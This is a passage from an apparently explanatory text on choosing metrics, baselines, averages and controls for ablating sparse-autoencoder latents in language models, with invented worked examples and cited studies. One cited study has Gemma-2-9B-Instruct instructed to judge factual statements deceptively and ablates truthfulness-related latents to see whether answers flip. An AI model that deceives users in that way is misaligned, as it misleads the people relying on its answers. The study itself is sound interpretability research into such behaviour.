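After the patch, Paris is less likely, and the model gives about 96% of the probability to the other tokens. Yet the logit difference moves halfway to zero, which wrongly suggests that the patch restored part of the answer. Probability and log probability would both show the failure.

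### Checking each logit separately

For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the logit or log probability of each answer as well as the logit difference. Checking each answer also helps when you can't tell what a latent does from either the logit difference or the probability. Suppose the autoencoder has a third latent, "not in Italy", which lowers the logit of Rome by 1.2 and doesn't change the logit of Paris. The table shows the effects of zeroing each latent on the Eiffel Tower prompt.

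| Latent set to zero | Paris logit | Rome logit | Logit difference | Probability of Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "European landmark" | −2 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −0.29 |
| "City name" | −2 | −2 | 0 | −0.18 |
| "Not in Italy" | 0 | +1.2 | −1.2 | −0.18 |

The first and third latents have the same effect on the logit difference, and the second and third have the same effect on the probability to two decimal places. The separate logits distinguish all three. They would also show whether zeroing the "Turkish" latent raised the logit of "Turkish" or lowered those of its competitors.

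Only differences between logits affect the output, so a single logit is also an incomplete measure. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest subtracting the mean logit from each logit, which removes any change common to all of them.

Heimersheim and Nanda advise calculating many metrics for every experiment, since running the model takes far more compute than calculating another metric from its output. They recommend that at least one metric be continuous and roughly linear in the logits, and they trust the logit difference most when the metrics disagree. They regard the evidence as stronger when the metrics agree. Agreement does make it less likely that the result is an artefact of one metric, but it cannot rule out a bad baseline or an unrepresentative prompt, because all the metrics come from the same edited run.

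The metric can also determine which method for finding important latents appears to work best. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) compared two predictors on 303 ablations of latents in Pythia-410M. The first was the size of the effect estimated from gradients, and the second was an effect on the chosen objective divided by the estimated change in the whole output distribution.

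| What the predictor had to match | Correlation for the gradient estimate | Correlation for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute size of the effect | 0.987 | 0.525 |
| Selected token's "probability-change fraction" | 0.506 | 0.935 |

The second outcome is presumably the selected token's share of the total change in probability. If so, the gradient estimate is better at finding latents with large effects, and the ratio is better at finding latents whose effects are concentrated on one token. Someone who reported only one outcome could make either predictor look clearly superior, depending on which outcome they chose.

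Accuracy is more useful for confirming a result than for finding one. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous metrics for exploring single components, but accept accuracy as a test of a whole circuit, where the question is whether the model still answers correctly. Zeroing nine latents together, which lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, is a test of this kind. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, recommends reporting a rate alongside a measure of size when ablating latents. For the name latents in GPT-2, reporting both would show that the ablations weakened the model's preference but that the model still gave the right name on nearly every prompt.

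## When should the whole output distribution be compared?

Unlike logit difference, probability and accuracy, KL divergence doesn't require the experimenter to name an answer in advance. This makes it useful when no answer is obvious, for example when an experimenter zeroes thousands of latents on ordinary web text. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it a good metric for comparing the model's full output rather than its performance on one task.

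KL divergence is never negative, so it doesn't distinguish edits that help a prediction from edits that harm it. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, zeroing the "European landmark" latent makes Paris less likely and gives a KL divergence of 0.206 nats, while clamping the latent at 12 makes Paris more likely and gives 0.285 nats. Both values indicate a noticeable change in the predictions, but not whether Paris became more or less likely.

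KL divergence detects the "city name" latent, which the logit difference missed. The table shows the effect of zeroing each of the three invented latents.

| Latent set to zero | Change in logit difference | Change in probability of Paris | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "European landmark" | −1.2 | −0.29 | 0.206 |
| "City name" | 0 | −0.18 | 0.154 |
| "Not in Italy" | −1.2 | −0.18 | 0.098 |

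### Changes unrelated to the task

A metric that compares the whole output distribution also counts irrelevant changes. Suppose the prompt is in block capitals, and the model gives "PARIS" a probability of 0.8, "Paris" 0.1 and other tokens 0.1. Zeroing a "block capitals" latent swaps the first two values. The KL divergence is 1.46 nats, seven times the effect of zeroing the landmark latent, although the two spellings of the city still have a total probability of 0.9.

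An experimenter who cares only about the city can add up the probabilities of all tokens that name the same city and calculate the KL divergence between the grouped distributions, which would be zero here. Grouping tokens can only lower the KL divergence or leave it unchanged, so it never creates an effect. But the experimenter again has to do some of the work of choosing answers.

### Which distribution comes first

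KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. The definition used so far puts the clean distribution first and weights each token by its clean probability, so it rises steeply when an edit takes probability away from tokens that were plausible under the clean distribution. With the edited distribution first, it rises steeply when an edit gives probability to tokens that had almost none under the clean distribution.

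| Edit to the landmark latent | Clean distribution first | Edited distribution first |
|---|---|---|
| From 4 to 3.6 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| From 4 to 0 | 0.206 | 0.274 |
| From 4 to 12 | 0.285 | 0.124 |

The order of the clean and edited distributions hardly matters for the smallest edit, but it determines which of the two large edits appears stronger. Clamping at 12 reduces the probabilities of Rome and the third token to nearly zero, which counts heavily when the clean distribution comes first. Zeroing raises the third token's probability from 0.042 to 0.202, which counts heavily when the edited distribution comes first.

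The difference can be greater when a clamp makes the model produce an unexpected word. If an edit raises one token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.1 and shrinks all the others in proportion, the KL divergence is 0.10 with the clean distribution first and 0.60 with the edited one first.

Published work uses both orders. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* puts the clean distribution first when it measures the effect of ablating latents. *C²R* (2026), a paper on training sparse autoencoders, puts the altered distribution first in a score for how well a reconstruction preserves the model's output. Numbers from the two papers would not be comparable even for the same edit.

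### Why weak latents almost disappear

KL divergence has its minimum where there is no edit. Its curve is therefore flat at that point, and for small edits it grows with the square of the edit. If each unit of activation adds w(t) to the logit of token t, then

KL ≈ ½ (r − z)² × Var(w),

where the variance is taken over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its clean probability. For the landmark latent, the variance is 0.0177.

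| Replacement value | Change in logit difference | KL divergence | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | −0.12 | 0.0015 | 0.0014 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0.043 | 0.035 |
| 0 | −1.2 | 0.206 | 0.142 |
| 12 | +2.4 | 0.285 | 0.567 |

Reducing the feature's activation from 4 to 3.6 has a tenth of the effect of zeroing it when measured by logit difference, but only about 1/140 when measured by KL divergence. KL divergence grows approximately with the square of the change, which accounts for a factor of 100. The rest arises because the output becomes more sensitive as Paris loses its lead. For clamping, the same approximation gives twice the true KL divergence because Paris is already close to certainty.

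Squaring also lets a few strong effects dominate an average. Suppose one latent lowers the logit difference by 0.12 on each of 100 prompts like this one, and another lowers it by 1.2 on one prompt and has no effect on the other 99. The first latent's average effect on the logit difference is ten times larger, but its average KL divergence is smaller, at 0.0015 against 0.0021. Taking the square root of each prompt's KL divergence before averaging ranks the first latent higher again, at 0.038 against 0.005.

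Effects that add up exactly in the logits do not add up in KL divergence. Suppose two latents each supply half of the landmark signal. Zeroing either one gives a KL divergence of 0.043 nats, and zeroing both gives 0.206, more than twice the sum of the separate effects. An experimenter looking for redundancy might wrongly conclude that each latent compensates when the other is removed. A test for backups should therefore use a measure roughly linear in the logits.

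### Predicting KL divergence before the ablation

For a latent in a real model, the approximation becomes

KL ≈ ½ (r − z)² dᵀGd,

where d is the decoder direction and G is a matrix that describes how sensitive the output distribution is to small changes in the internal state. The number dᵀGd takes the place of the variance in the invented model. G depends on the prompt and the layer but not on the latent, and an experimenter can obtain it from derivatives of the unedited model.

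*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* tested this prediction on the same 303 ablations in Pythia-410M. The researcher had chosen 71 latents from layer 12 using 18 sets of contexts, then zeroed them on 18 other sets, where 57 of the latents fired. The predicted and measured KL divergences had a rank correlation of 0.997. This is strong evidence that the formula can rank zero ablations in this autoencoder without running them.

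The latent's activation alone had a rank correlation of 0.896 with the measured KL divergence. Much of the ranking therefore reflects how strongly each latent fired, and so how large the edit was. A latent may rank near the top because it was very active on that prompt, even if the model is not especially sensitive to its direction.

The formula also doesn't predict how an ablation will affect a particular answer. The gradient estimate did this better in these ablations, and its sign indicates whether an ablation should help or hurt the answer. An experimenter could use the quadratic prediction to find latents that matter to the output in general, and the gradient to find those that matter to one answer.

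Effect sizes can still be wrong when the rank correlation is high, and these errors grow with the size of the edit. The same paper derives a correction that grows with the cube of the edit size, with one part from the skew of the effects on the logits and another from the curvature of the later layers. On four prompts in Pythia-410M, including the curvature reduced the average error in the estimated correction by about 95%. The invented model has no such curvature because its logits change linearly with the edit.

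KL divergence is also useful for checking side effects, where the experimenter wants to detect any change. The paper compared two ways of steering Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, neither of which used latents. A 20-question multiple-choice test showed no difference between them, but their KL divergences on unrelated prompts differed by a factor of 36 to 50. By the square rule, the underlying changes in the logits differed by a factor of only about six or seven.

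### Why automated circuit discovery adopted it

An algorithm that tests thousands of edits needs a metric that works without a person checking each result. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes such an algorithm for connections between attention heads and MLP layers, not for latents. The algorithm works back from the output towards the input, replacing the value at each connection with the value from a corrupted prompt. If the KL divergence from the full model rises by less than a threshold, it deletes the connection permanently.

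GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 of these connections. For the task of predicting a war's end year that is later than its start year, the algorithm kept 68, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

Earlier studies used a different metric for each task, such as logit difference for names and probability difference for years. With KL divergence, Conmy and colleagues could use one metric for all their language tasks without specifying correct answers. Their algorithm did better on the name task with KL divergence than with logit difference, but KL divergence wasn't always the best choice. The algorithm did well at completing Python documentation when it used that task's own metric.

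KL divergence's lack of a sign is an advantage when a circuit leaves out suppressors. Suppose the helpful parts of a model add 3 to the logit difference and the suppressors subtract 1, for a total of 2. A circuit with all the helpful parts and no suppressors reaches 3, which looks better than the full model. Heimersheim and Nanda describe KL divergence as a proposed remedy because it penalises deviations in either direction.

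KL divergence is an incomplete remedy because it depends only on the model's net output. A circuit with two-thirds of the helpers and no suppressors also reaches a logit difference of 2. If its other logits match the full model's too, its KL divergence from the full model is zero. Such a match is less likely to hold across many prompts, so using a varied set offers some protection.

The square rule can also make the result depend on the order in which the algorithm deletes latents. Suppose ten identical latents each supply a tenth of the landmark signal, and the algorithm deletes any latent whose removal raises the KL divergence by less than 0.01.

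| Latents already deleted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase from deleting one more | 0.0015 | 0.0047 | 0.0082 | 0.0122 |

The algorithm would delete the first three it reached and keep the other seven, although all ten do the same thing. A threshold on how much each deletion changes the logit difference would treat all ten alike. Conmy and colleagues report one case where the search order affected their results, though not necessarily for this reason.

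### How many tokens a latent affects

KL divergence measures the size of a change but not how widely it spreads across the vocabulary. An early measure of spread for latents comes from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. In 2024, its researchers at OpenAI ablated latents one at a time in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and recorded the change in every logit over 16 token positions. At each position, they subtracted the median change to remove any shift common to all logits. They then calculated

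effective number = (Σ |v|)² / Σ v²,

where v is the change in one logit at one position. If n logits change by the same amount and the rest stay fixed, the result is n. Doubling every change leaves it the same.

Ablating a latent affected 10 to 14% of the possible combinations of token and position. Ablating a single entry of the internal state affected 60%, close to the 64% expected from random changes. The latents' effects were therefore much more concentrated, but still broad in absolute terms, since 10 to 14% of GPT-2's vocabulary is about 5,000 to 7,000 tokens at each position.

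This measure gives a very unlikely token the same weight as the most likely one. A latent could therefore look diffuse because it changes thousands of irrelevant logits, even if it affects only two plausible words. KL divergence would mostly ignore the irrelevant logits.

### Change in next-token loss

On ordinary text, measuring the change in prediction loss also doesn't require choosing an answer, because the next token in the text serves as the answer. Unlike KL divergence, this change can be negative. The table shows how the loss on the Eiffel Tower prompt would change for each possible next token.

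| Actual next token | Clean probability | After zeroing | After clamping at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.844 | +0.427 | −0.157 |
| Rome | 0.114 | −0.772 | +2.243 |
| other | 0.042 | −1.573 | +3.843 |
| Average, weighted by clean probability | | +0.206 | +0.285 |

The averages equal the KL divergences. KL divergence is the average rise in loss that an edit would cause if each token followed as often as the clean model predicts. In real text, tokens follow with other frequencies, π(t), and the average change in loss is

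KL + Σ (π(t) − p(t)) · ln( p(t) / q(t) ).

The added sum can be negative. Suppose the model is overconfident, and texts like this continue with Paris 60% of the time, Rome 25% and the third token 15%. Zeroing the latent then lowers the average loss by 0.17 nats, because it brings the predictions closer to the real frequencies, but the KL divergence is still 0.206. So the change in loss shows whether the latent helps the model predict text, and the KL divergence shows how much the model's predictions depend on it.

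Loss is also noisier than KL divergence because it uses only the one token that actually came next at each position. If every position resembled this one and tokens followed the model's predicted probabilities, it would take about 7 positions for the standard error of the loss change to fall to the average effect of zeroing, and about 1,300 for it to fall to the average effect of the edit from 4 to 3.6. KL divergence avoids this source of noise by averaging over the whole vocabulary at every position, though it still varies between prompts.

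Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much zero ablation raised the loss. In their ten models, about 1% of the latents together reproduce the direction of the extreme internal values. This group accounted for 2 to 66 times its proportional share of the total effect, so a total or average over all latents could mostly reflect this group.

To check whether the metric caused their unstable rankings, they repeated the experiment on GPT-2 with ten autoencoders and both measures. The table shows how many of the top 50 latents had a close counterpart in an autoencoder trained with a different random seed.

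| Autoencoder and positions used for ranking | Ranked by loss | Ranked by KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, all positions | 5.5% | 4.9% |
| Standard, without the first position | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Trained without the dominant direction, all positions | 65.4% | 77.0% |

Switching from loss to KL divergence did not improve the ranking when the first position was included. Excluding that position, whose extreme values had distorted the rankings, greatly improved the results for both metrics. KL divergence then selected more reproducible latents than loss did, plausibly because it is less noisy, though Delisle and Tan did not test this explanation.

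## How do averaging, scaling and controls change the conclusion?

Two experimenters with the same logit differences can reach different conclusions if one averages the signed effects and the other averages their absolute values. Zeroing the invented "European landmark" latent lowers the right answer's lead by 1.2 on the Eiffel Tower prompt and raises it by 1.2 on the Colosseum prompt. The average signed effect is 0, so the first experimenter could call the latent irrelevant. The average absolute effect is 1.2, so the second could call it important.

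### Which tokens to average over

On ordinary text, the average also depends on which tokens the experimenter includes. Suppose the landmark latent fires on 1% of tokens, and zeroing it raises the prediction loss by 0.4 nats on those tokens. A dense latent fires on 40% of tokens and has a much weaker effect.

| Latent | Tokens where it fires | Rise in loss on those tokens | Rise in loss over all tokens |
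|---|---|---|---|
| "European landmark" | 1% | 0.4 | 0.004 |
| Dense latent | 40% | 0.02 | 0.008 |

Ablating the dense latent has twice the effect of ablating the landmark latent when averaged over all tokens, but the landmark latent's effect is 20 times as large when each is averaged only over the tokens where it fires. The first average measures how much the model's predictions depend on a latent overall, so it largely reflects how often the latent fires. The second is better for finding out what a latent does when it is active.

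Averaging only over tokens where the latent is active can miss effects on later tokens where it is inactive. Averaging over every token from the point where the latent first activates would include these effects.

A latent that rarely fires may also have too few active tokens to average. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* measured effects only where a latent fired, and required at least eight contexts with a nonzero effect. Of the 12,900 latents selected in a standard autoencoder for a task about cities and countries, 5,185 had fewer than eight such contexts.

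Pooling different kinds of token can create a pattern that hardly exists within any one kind. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) compared two predictors of a latent's effect in Qwen3-8B: the angle between the internal state and the latent's direction, and a score that also grows with the length of the internal state. The angle won 80 to 87% of comparisons across all tokens but only 40 to 70% among tokens whose internal states had similar lengths, so most of its apparent advantage came from differences between short and long states.

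### Effects that cancel

A signed average shows whether a latent helps or harms the right answer across a set of prompts, while an average of absolute effects shows how much the output depends on the latent in either direction. Random errors don't cancel in the absolute average. If each measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.15, a latent with no effect would still appear to have an average absolute effect of about 0.12.

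Whether the absolute value is taken before or after averaging also matters. Guo and colleagues compared sets of latents by averaging each set's effects over prompts and then taking the absolute value. This measure treats helpful and harmful sets alike, but a set that helps on half of the prompts and does equal harm on the other half would score 0.

The effects of latents in a set can also cancel each other out. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge factual statements deceptively and zeroed sets of latents at the last token of the prompt. The chosen latents ranked high both in alignment with a truthfulness probe and in how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The share of answers that flipped between "True" and "False" peaked with about 96 latents zeroed and fell as more were zeroed, because the lowest-ranked latents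 pushed the answer the other way.

On 800 statements, zeroing 16 of these latents changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The flip rate of 11% shows that the latents affect the answer, and the separate counts show that they mostly supported "True". Accuracy did not rise from its 40% under the deceptive instruction, but someone who saw only the flip rate might have wrongly concluded that the ablation made the model more honest.

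Effects measured as vectors of logit changes can cancel in more ways when averaged than effects measured as single numbers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, only 25 of the 10,632 city-and-country latents with enough data, across three autoencoders, changed the logits in one consistent direction. Averaging the vectors over contexts before measuring their size would therefore understate how much most of these latents change the logits on a single prompt.

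### The second baseline inside a percentage

Percentages make effects look comparable between tasks, but each one depends on what counts as 100%. Zeroing the landmark latent on the Eiffel Tower prompt lowers the logit difference by 1.2. Suppose that the Paris logit is 2 below the Rome logit on the Colosseum prompt, and that zeroing every latent on the Eiffel Tower prompt would put the Paris logit 0.4 below the Rome logit.

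| What counts as 100% | Size | Share due to the latent |
|---|---|---|
| The clean logit difference | 2 | 60% |
| The fall from zeroing every latent | 2.4 | 50% |
| The gap between the two prompts | 4 | 30% |

The experimenter uses zero as the latent's baseline in all three rows, but the denominator contains a second baseline. In Marks and colleagues' circuit score, for example, this is a model with everything set to its average.

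The same issue affects a common score for whole autoencoders, called loss recovered. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, describe it as a normalised measure of how much the prediction loss rises when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original activations. In symbols,

loss recovered = 1 − (L(reconstruction) − L(clean)) / (L(reference) − L(clean)),

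where L is the prediction loss. The reference is usually a run in which zeros replace the activations. That run can be so bad that almost any reconstruction looks good beside it. Suppose the clean loss is 3.0 and the reconstruction raises it to 3.3.

| Reference | Loss of the reference | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 11 | 96% |
| Average activations | 7 | 92.5% |

A second autoencoder that raised the loss by only 0.1 would score 99% against the zero reference. Its loss increase is a third of the first autoencoder's, but their scores differ by less than three points.

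Conmy has said he doesn't consider zero ablation a great baseline here. The team kept it mostly for continuity with Anthropic's earlier work, and partly because a mean baseline is harder to explain, since it requires specifying which texts the mean comes from. They also published the underlying losses so that readers could rescale them. Another proposed metric is how much less compute it would take to train a model with the same loss as the damaged one. This is easier to interpret but requires data from smaller models.

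A score near 100% can also hide a failure on particular tokens. Naihin and Stambler compared a standard autoencoder with one that relies less on the length of the internal state when deciding which latents fire. Both scored 0.993 on a measure of preserved prediction loss. But on the quarter of tokens with the longest internal states, the standard autoencoder's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the originals. Later layers rescale the state before they use it, which may be why the loss hardly rose.

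The standard autoencoder explained 77% of the variance over all tokens, but its score on that quarter was −184, where 1 is perfect. Part of this contrast arises because the second score divides the error by the variance within the quarter, which is much smaller than the variance over all tokens.

### Averaging ratios

An experimenter can combine results from many prompts into one percentage by averaging the numerator and denominator separately and then dividing, or by calculating a percentage for each prompt and averaging those. Miller and colleagues compared the two methods on the published circuit of attention heads for the name task, scoring the circuit by the share of the full model's logit difference that it retains. Averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores than dividing the averages, which was the original method.

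An invented example shows how far apart the two can be.

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1,000% |

Dividing the averages gives 95%, while averaging the percentages gives 387%. The third prompt accounts for most of the 387%, because the denominator is the full model's logit difference, which is close to zero on that prompt. If the full model slightly favours the wrong answer, the percentage changes sign. A circuit that moves the logit difference from −0.5 to +1 would score −200%, although it does better than the full model.

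Dividing the averages is less fragile, but it gives more weight to prompts on which the model is confident, and it hides how much scores vary between prompts. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the prompts, stretched up to 50%. Scores were also consistently higher when the sentence named the repeated person first, so the mix of sentence forms affects the overall score.

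They conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts, and they encourage researchers to report the worst case as well as the average. The extreme scores may only reflect small denominators. The wide interquartile range is harder to dismiss because it excludes those scores. For a latent, the raw effects on each prompt would show whether the scores vary because of small denominators or because the effect itself varies.

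### Comparing with other latents

Ablating the chosen latents may have a large effect simply because it disturbs the model, rather than because it removes the information they carry. The usual check is to ablate other latents in the same way. The nine latents whose removal cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4% come from a larger experiment in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, which covered three autoencoder designs and four tasks that Gemma-2-2B must infer from its prompt.

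For each combination, the researchers selected latents that fired on at least 90% of the task's prompts, which gave between 4 and 78 latents. They zeroed all the latents in each set at once and compared the result with zeroing 20 random sets matched for size, firing rate and strength. The table gives accuracy after zeroing the selected latents, followed by the average for the random sets.

| Task | Standard | TopK | Matryoshka (a TopK variant) |
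|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the word that followed an earlier sequence | 95.7 / 98.3 | 65.1 / 95.7 | 64.3 / 95.8 |
| Giving the label for a set of trigger words | 76.5 / 93.4 | 18.4 / 93.6 | 19.9 / 94.7 |
| Completing rules about invented categories | 71.3 / 94.4 | 47.1 / 95.7 | 17.9 / 92.1 |
| Translating a word | 89.9 / 98.7 | 72.9 / 98.2 | 66.0 / 97.5 |

Accuracy started at 100% because the researchers kept only prompts that the model had answered correctly, so any disturbance could only lower it. The selected latents lowered it by 4.3 to 82.1 points, or by 2.6 to 75.2 points after subtracting the fall caused by the random sets. The largest raw fall was for the invented rules with the Matryoshka autoencoder, but the largest fall after subtraction was for the trigger words with TopK.

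The researchers report very small p-values for these differences, but their test compares the selected set with the average of the random sets. With enough random draws, the result could be significant even if many random sets did more damage than the selected one. Comparing each difference with the spread between random sets is more informative. For the trigger words with TopK, the random sets had a standard deviation of 4 points, and the selected set lies almost 19 standard deviations below their average. Even the smallest difference, 2.6 points, is more than six standard deviations.

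Random latents are too weak a control if they match the selected ones only in number. Naihin and Stambler's autoencoders have 65,536 latents, of which about 80 fire on a typical token. If an experimenter zeroed nine latents at random, the ablation would change nothing on about 99% of tokens, because none of the nine would be active. A selected set that fires on every prompt would have a larger effect than this control even if it carried no information about the task.

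In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) found an extreme case of silent latents in a toy model. These latents never fired when the matching feature was present, so ablating them had no effect, but adding their decoder directions changed the output strongly and specifically.

Tiwari and colleagues show how much the choice of control matters. Each set in this comparison has 16 latents.

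| Latents set to zero | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| Aligned with the probe, and the answer is sensitive to them | 13% |
| Aligned with the probe only | 6% |
| Random | 1% |
| Chosen by alignment with the probe and by activation | 17.6% |

The first set looks 13 times as effective as random latents, but only about twice as effective as other latents aligned with the probe. The random sets matched the first set only in number of latents and left the output distribution almost unchanged, so many of their latents were probably inactive. Activation seems to matter a great deal, because the latents in the last row, which were chosen with activation in mind, flipped more answers than the first set.

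A good control therefore matches how often the latents fire on the test prompts, how strongly they fire and how large the edit is. But the control latents shouldn't be chosen because they push the same answer by the same amount. They would then have the same effect by construction, and the comparison would hide a real contribution.

### Intended and unintended effects

A random control tests whether ablating other latents would do the same damage. A separate test can measure what else the ablation changes. Naihin and Stambler used a probe to select the latents that best identified a concept, zeroed them, and split the resulting logit changes into an intended effect on that concept and an unintended effect on others. The table gives the intended effect divided by the unintended one.

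| Latents set to zero | 2 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard autoencoder | 5.6 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Autoencoder that relies less on length | 8.4 | 9.5 | 14.1 | 13.9 | 21.8 |

With 500 latents, the standard autoencoder had an intended effect of 0.44 and an unintended effect of 0.30, while the other had 0.37 and 0.017. Measuring only the target concept would have slightly favored the standard autoencoder, even though its ablation affected other concepts about two-thirds as much as the target. Naihin and Stambler attribute these unintended effects to latents that respond mainly to the length of the internal state and so affect many concepts at once.

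Like other percentages and ratios, this ratio is sensitive to small values. With two latents, the unintended effects were only 0.0028 and 0.0007, so a tiny change in either would change the ratio considerably. Reporting the ratio's two parts separately avoids this problem. The unintended effect also includes only the concepts that the experimenter thought to measure.

Tiwari and colleagues used two other checks for side effects. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, and the KL divergence from the clean output averaged 0.11 nats for the latents in both lists. These results make a general breakdown unlikely, but both checks cover only the next token on the same kind of prompt.

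### Results that depend on selection

An experimenter who tests many latents and reports the strongest will overstate its effect. Suppose 1,000 latents have no effect, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.1. The largest of the 1,000 results would be about 0.32 on average, which would look convincing if the experimenter had tested only one latent. Measuring that latent again on new prompts would give about 0 on average.

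This is why researchers select latents on one set of prompts and measure them on another. Tiwari and colleagues ranked latents on half of their statements and ablated them on the other half. Ablating the 28 latents that ranked high in both lists flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for latents aligned only with the probe and 1% for random ones. The three groups ranked in the same order as before, but the lead over the probe-only latents was smaller. In five repetitions with resampled data and sets of 23 latents, the rates were 10.5%, 5.9% and 1%, with standard deviations of about 1.7, 1.6 and 0.2 percentage points.

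Guo and colleagues used held-out prompts to compare ways of choosing up to ten latents per task. In every combination of model and task, sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or a probe's coefficients. The advantage remained after they divided the effects by the size of the edit, and the uncertainty intervals excluded zero. On average, the gradient method did better than the more elaborate statistical method from their "Turkish" example in three models and worse in Gemma-2-2B.

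An uncertainty interval covers only the sources of variation that went into it. Prompts that share a template tend to give similar effects, so 1,000 of them contain less information than 1,000 unrelated prompts. If there are ten templates with 100 prompts each, and the correlation between effects within a template is 0.2, the effective number of prompts is

1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.2) ≈ 48.

An interval that treated all 1,000 as independent would be less than a quarter as wide as it should be. Guo and colleagues group prompts by task, answer and length and treat the groups as independent. They note that accounting for shared templates would relax this assumption.

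Testing on held-out prompts doesn't correct for choosing a baseline after seeing the results. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, zeroing the landmark latent lowers the logit difference by 1.2, while setting it to its task average at that position lowers it by only 0.12. This gap isn't due to chance, so it would reappear on new prompts about famous Paris landmarks. An experimenter could therefore choose zero to make the latent look important or the average to make it look unimportant, and either result would replicate.

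The only protection is to fix the baseline, metric, tokens and controls in advance, or to report every combination tried. Guo and colleagues report that they planned the ablations of single latents in advance. They planned the comparison of sets before running it, but after seeing their overall results. Readers can therefore treat the single-latent ablations as a test of a prediction and be more cautious about the comparison of sets.
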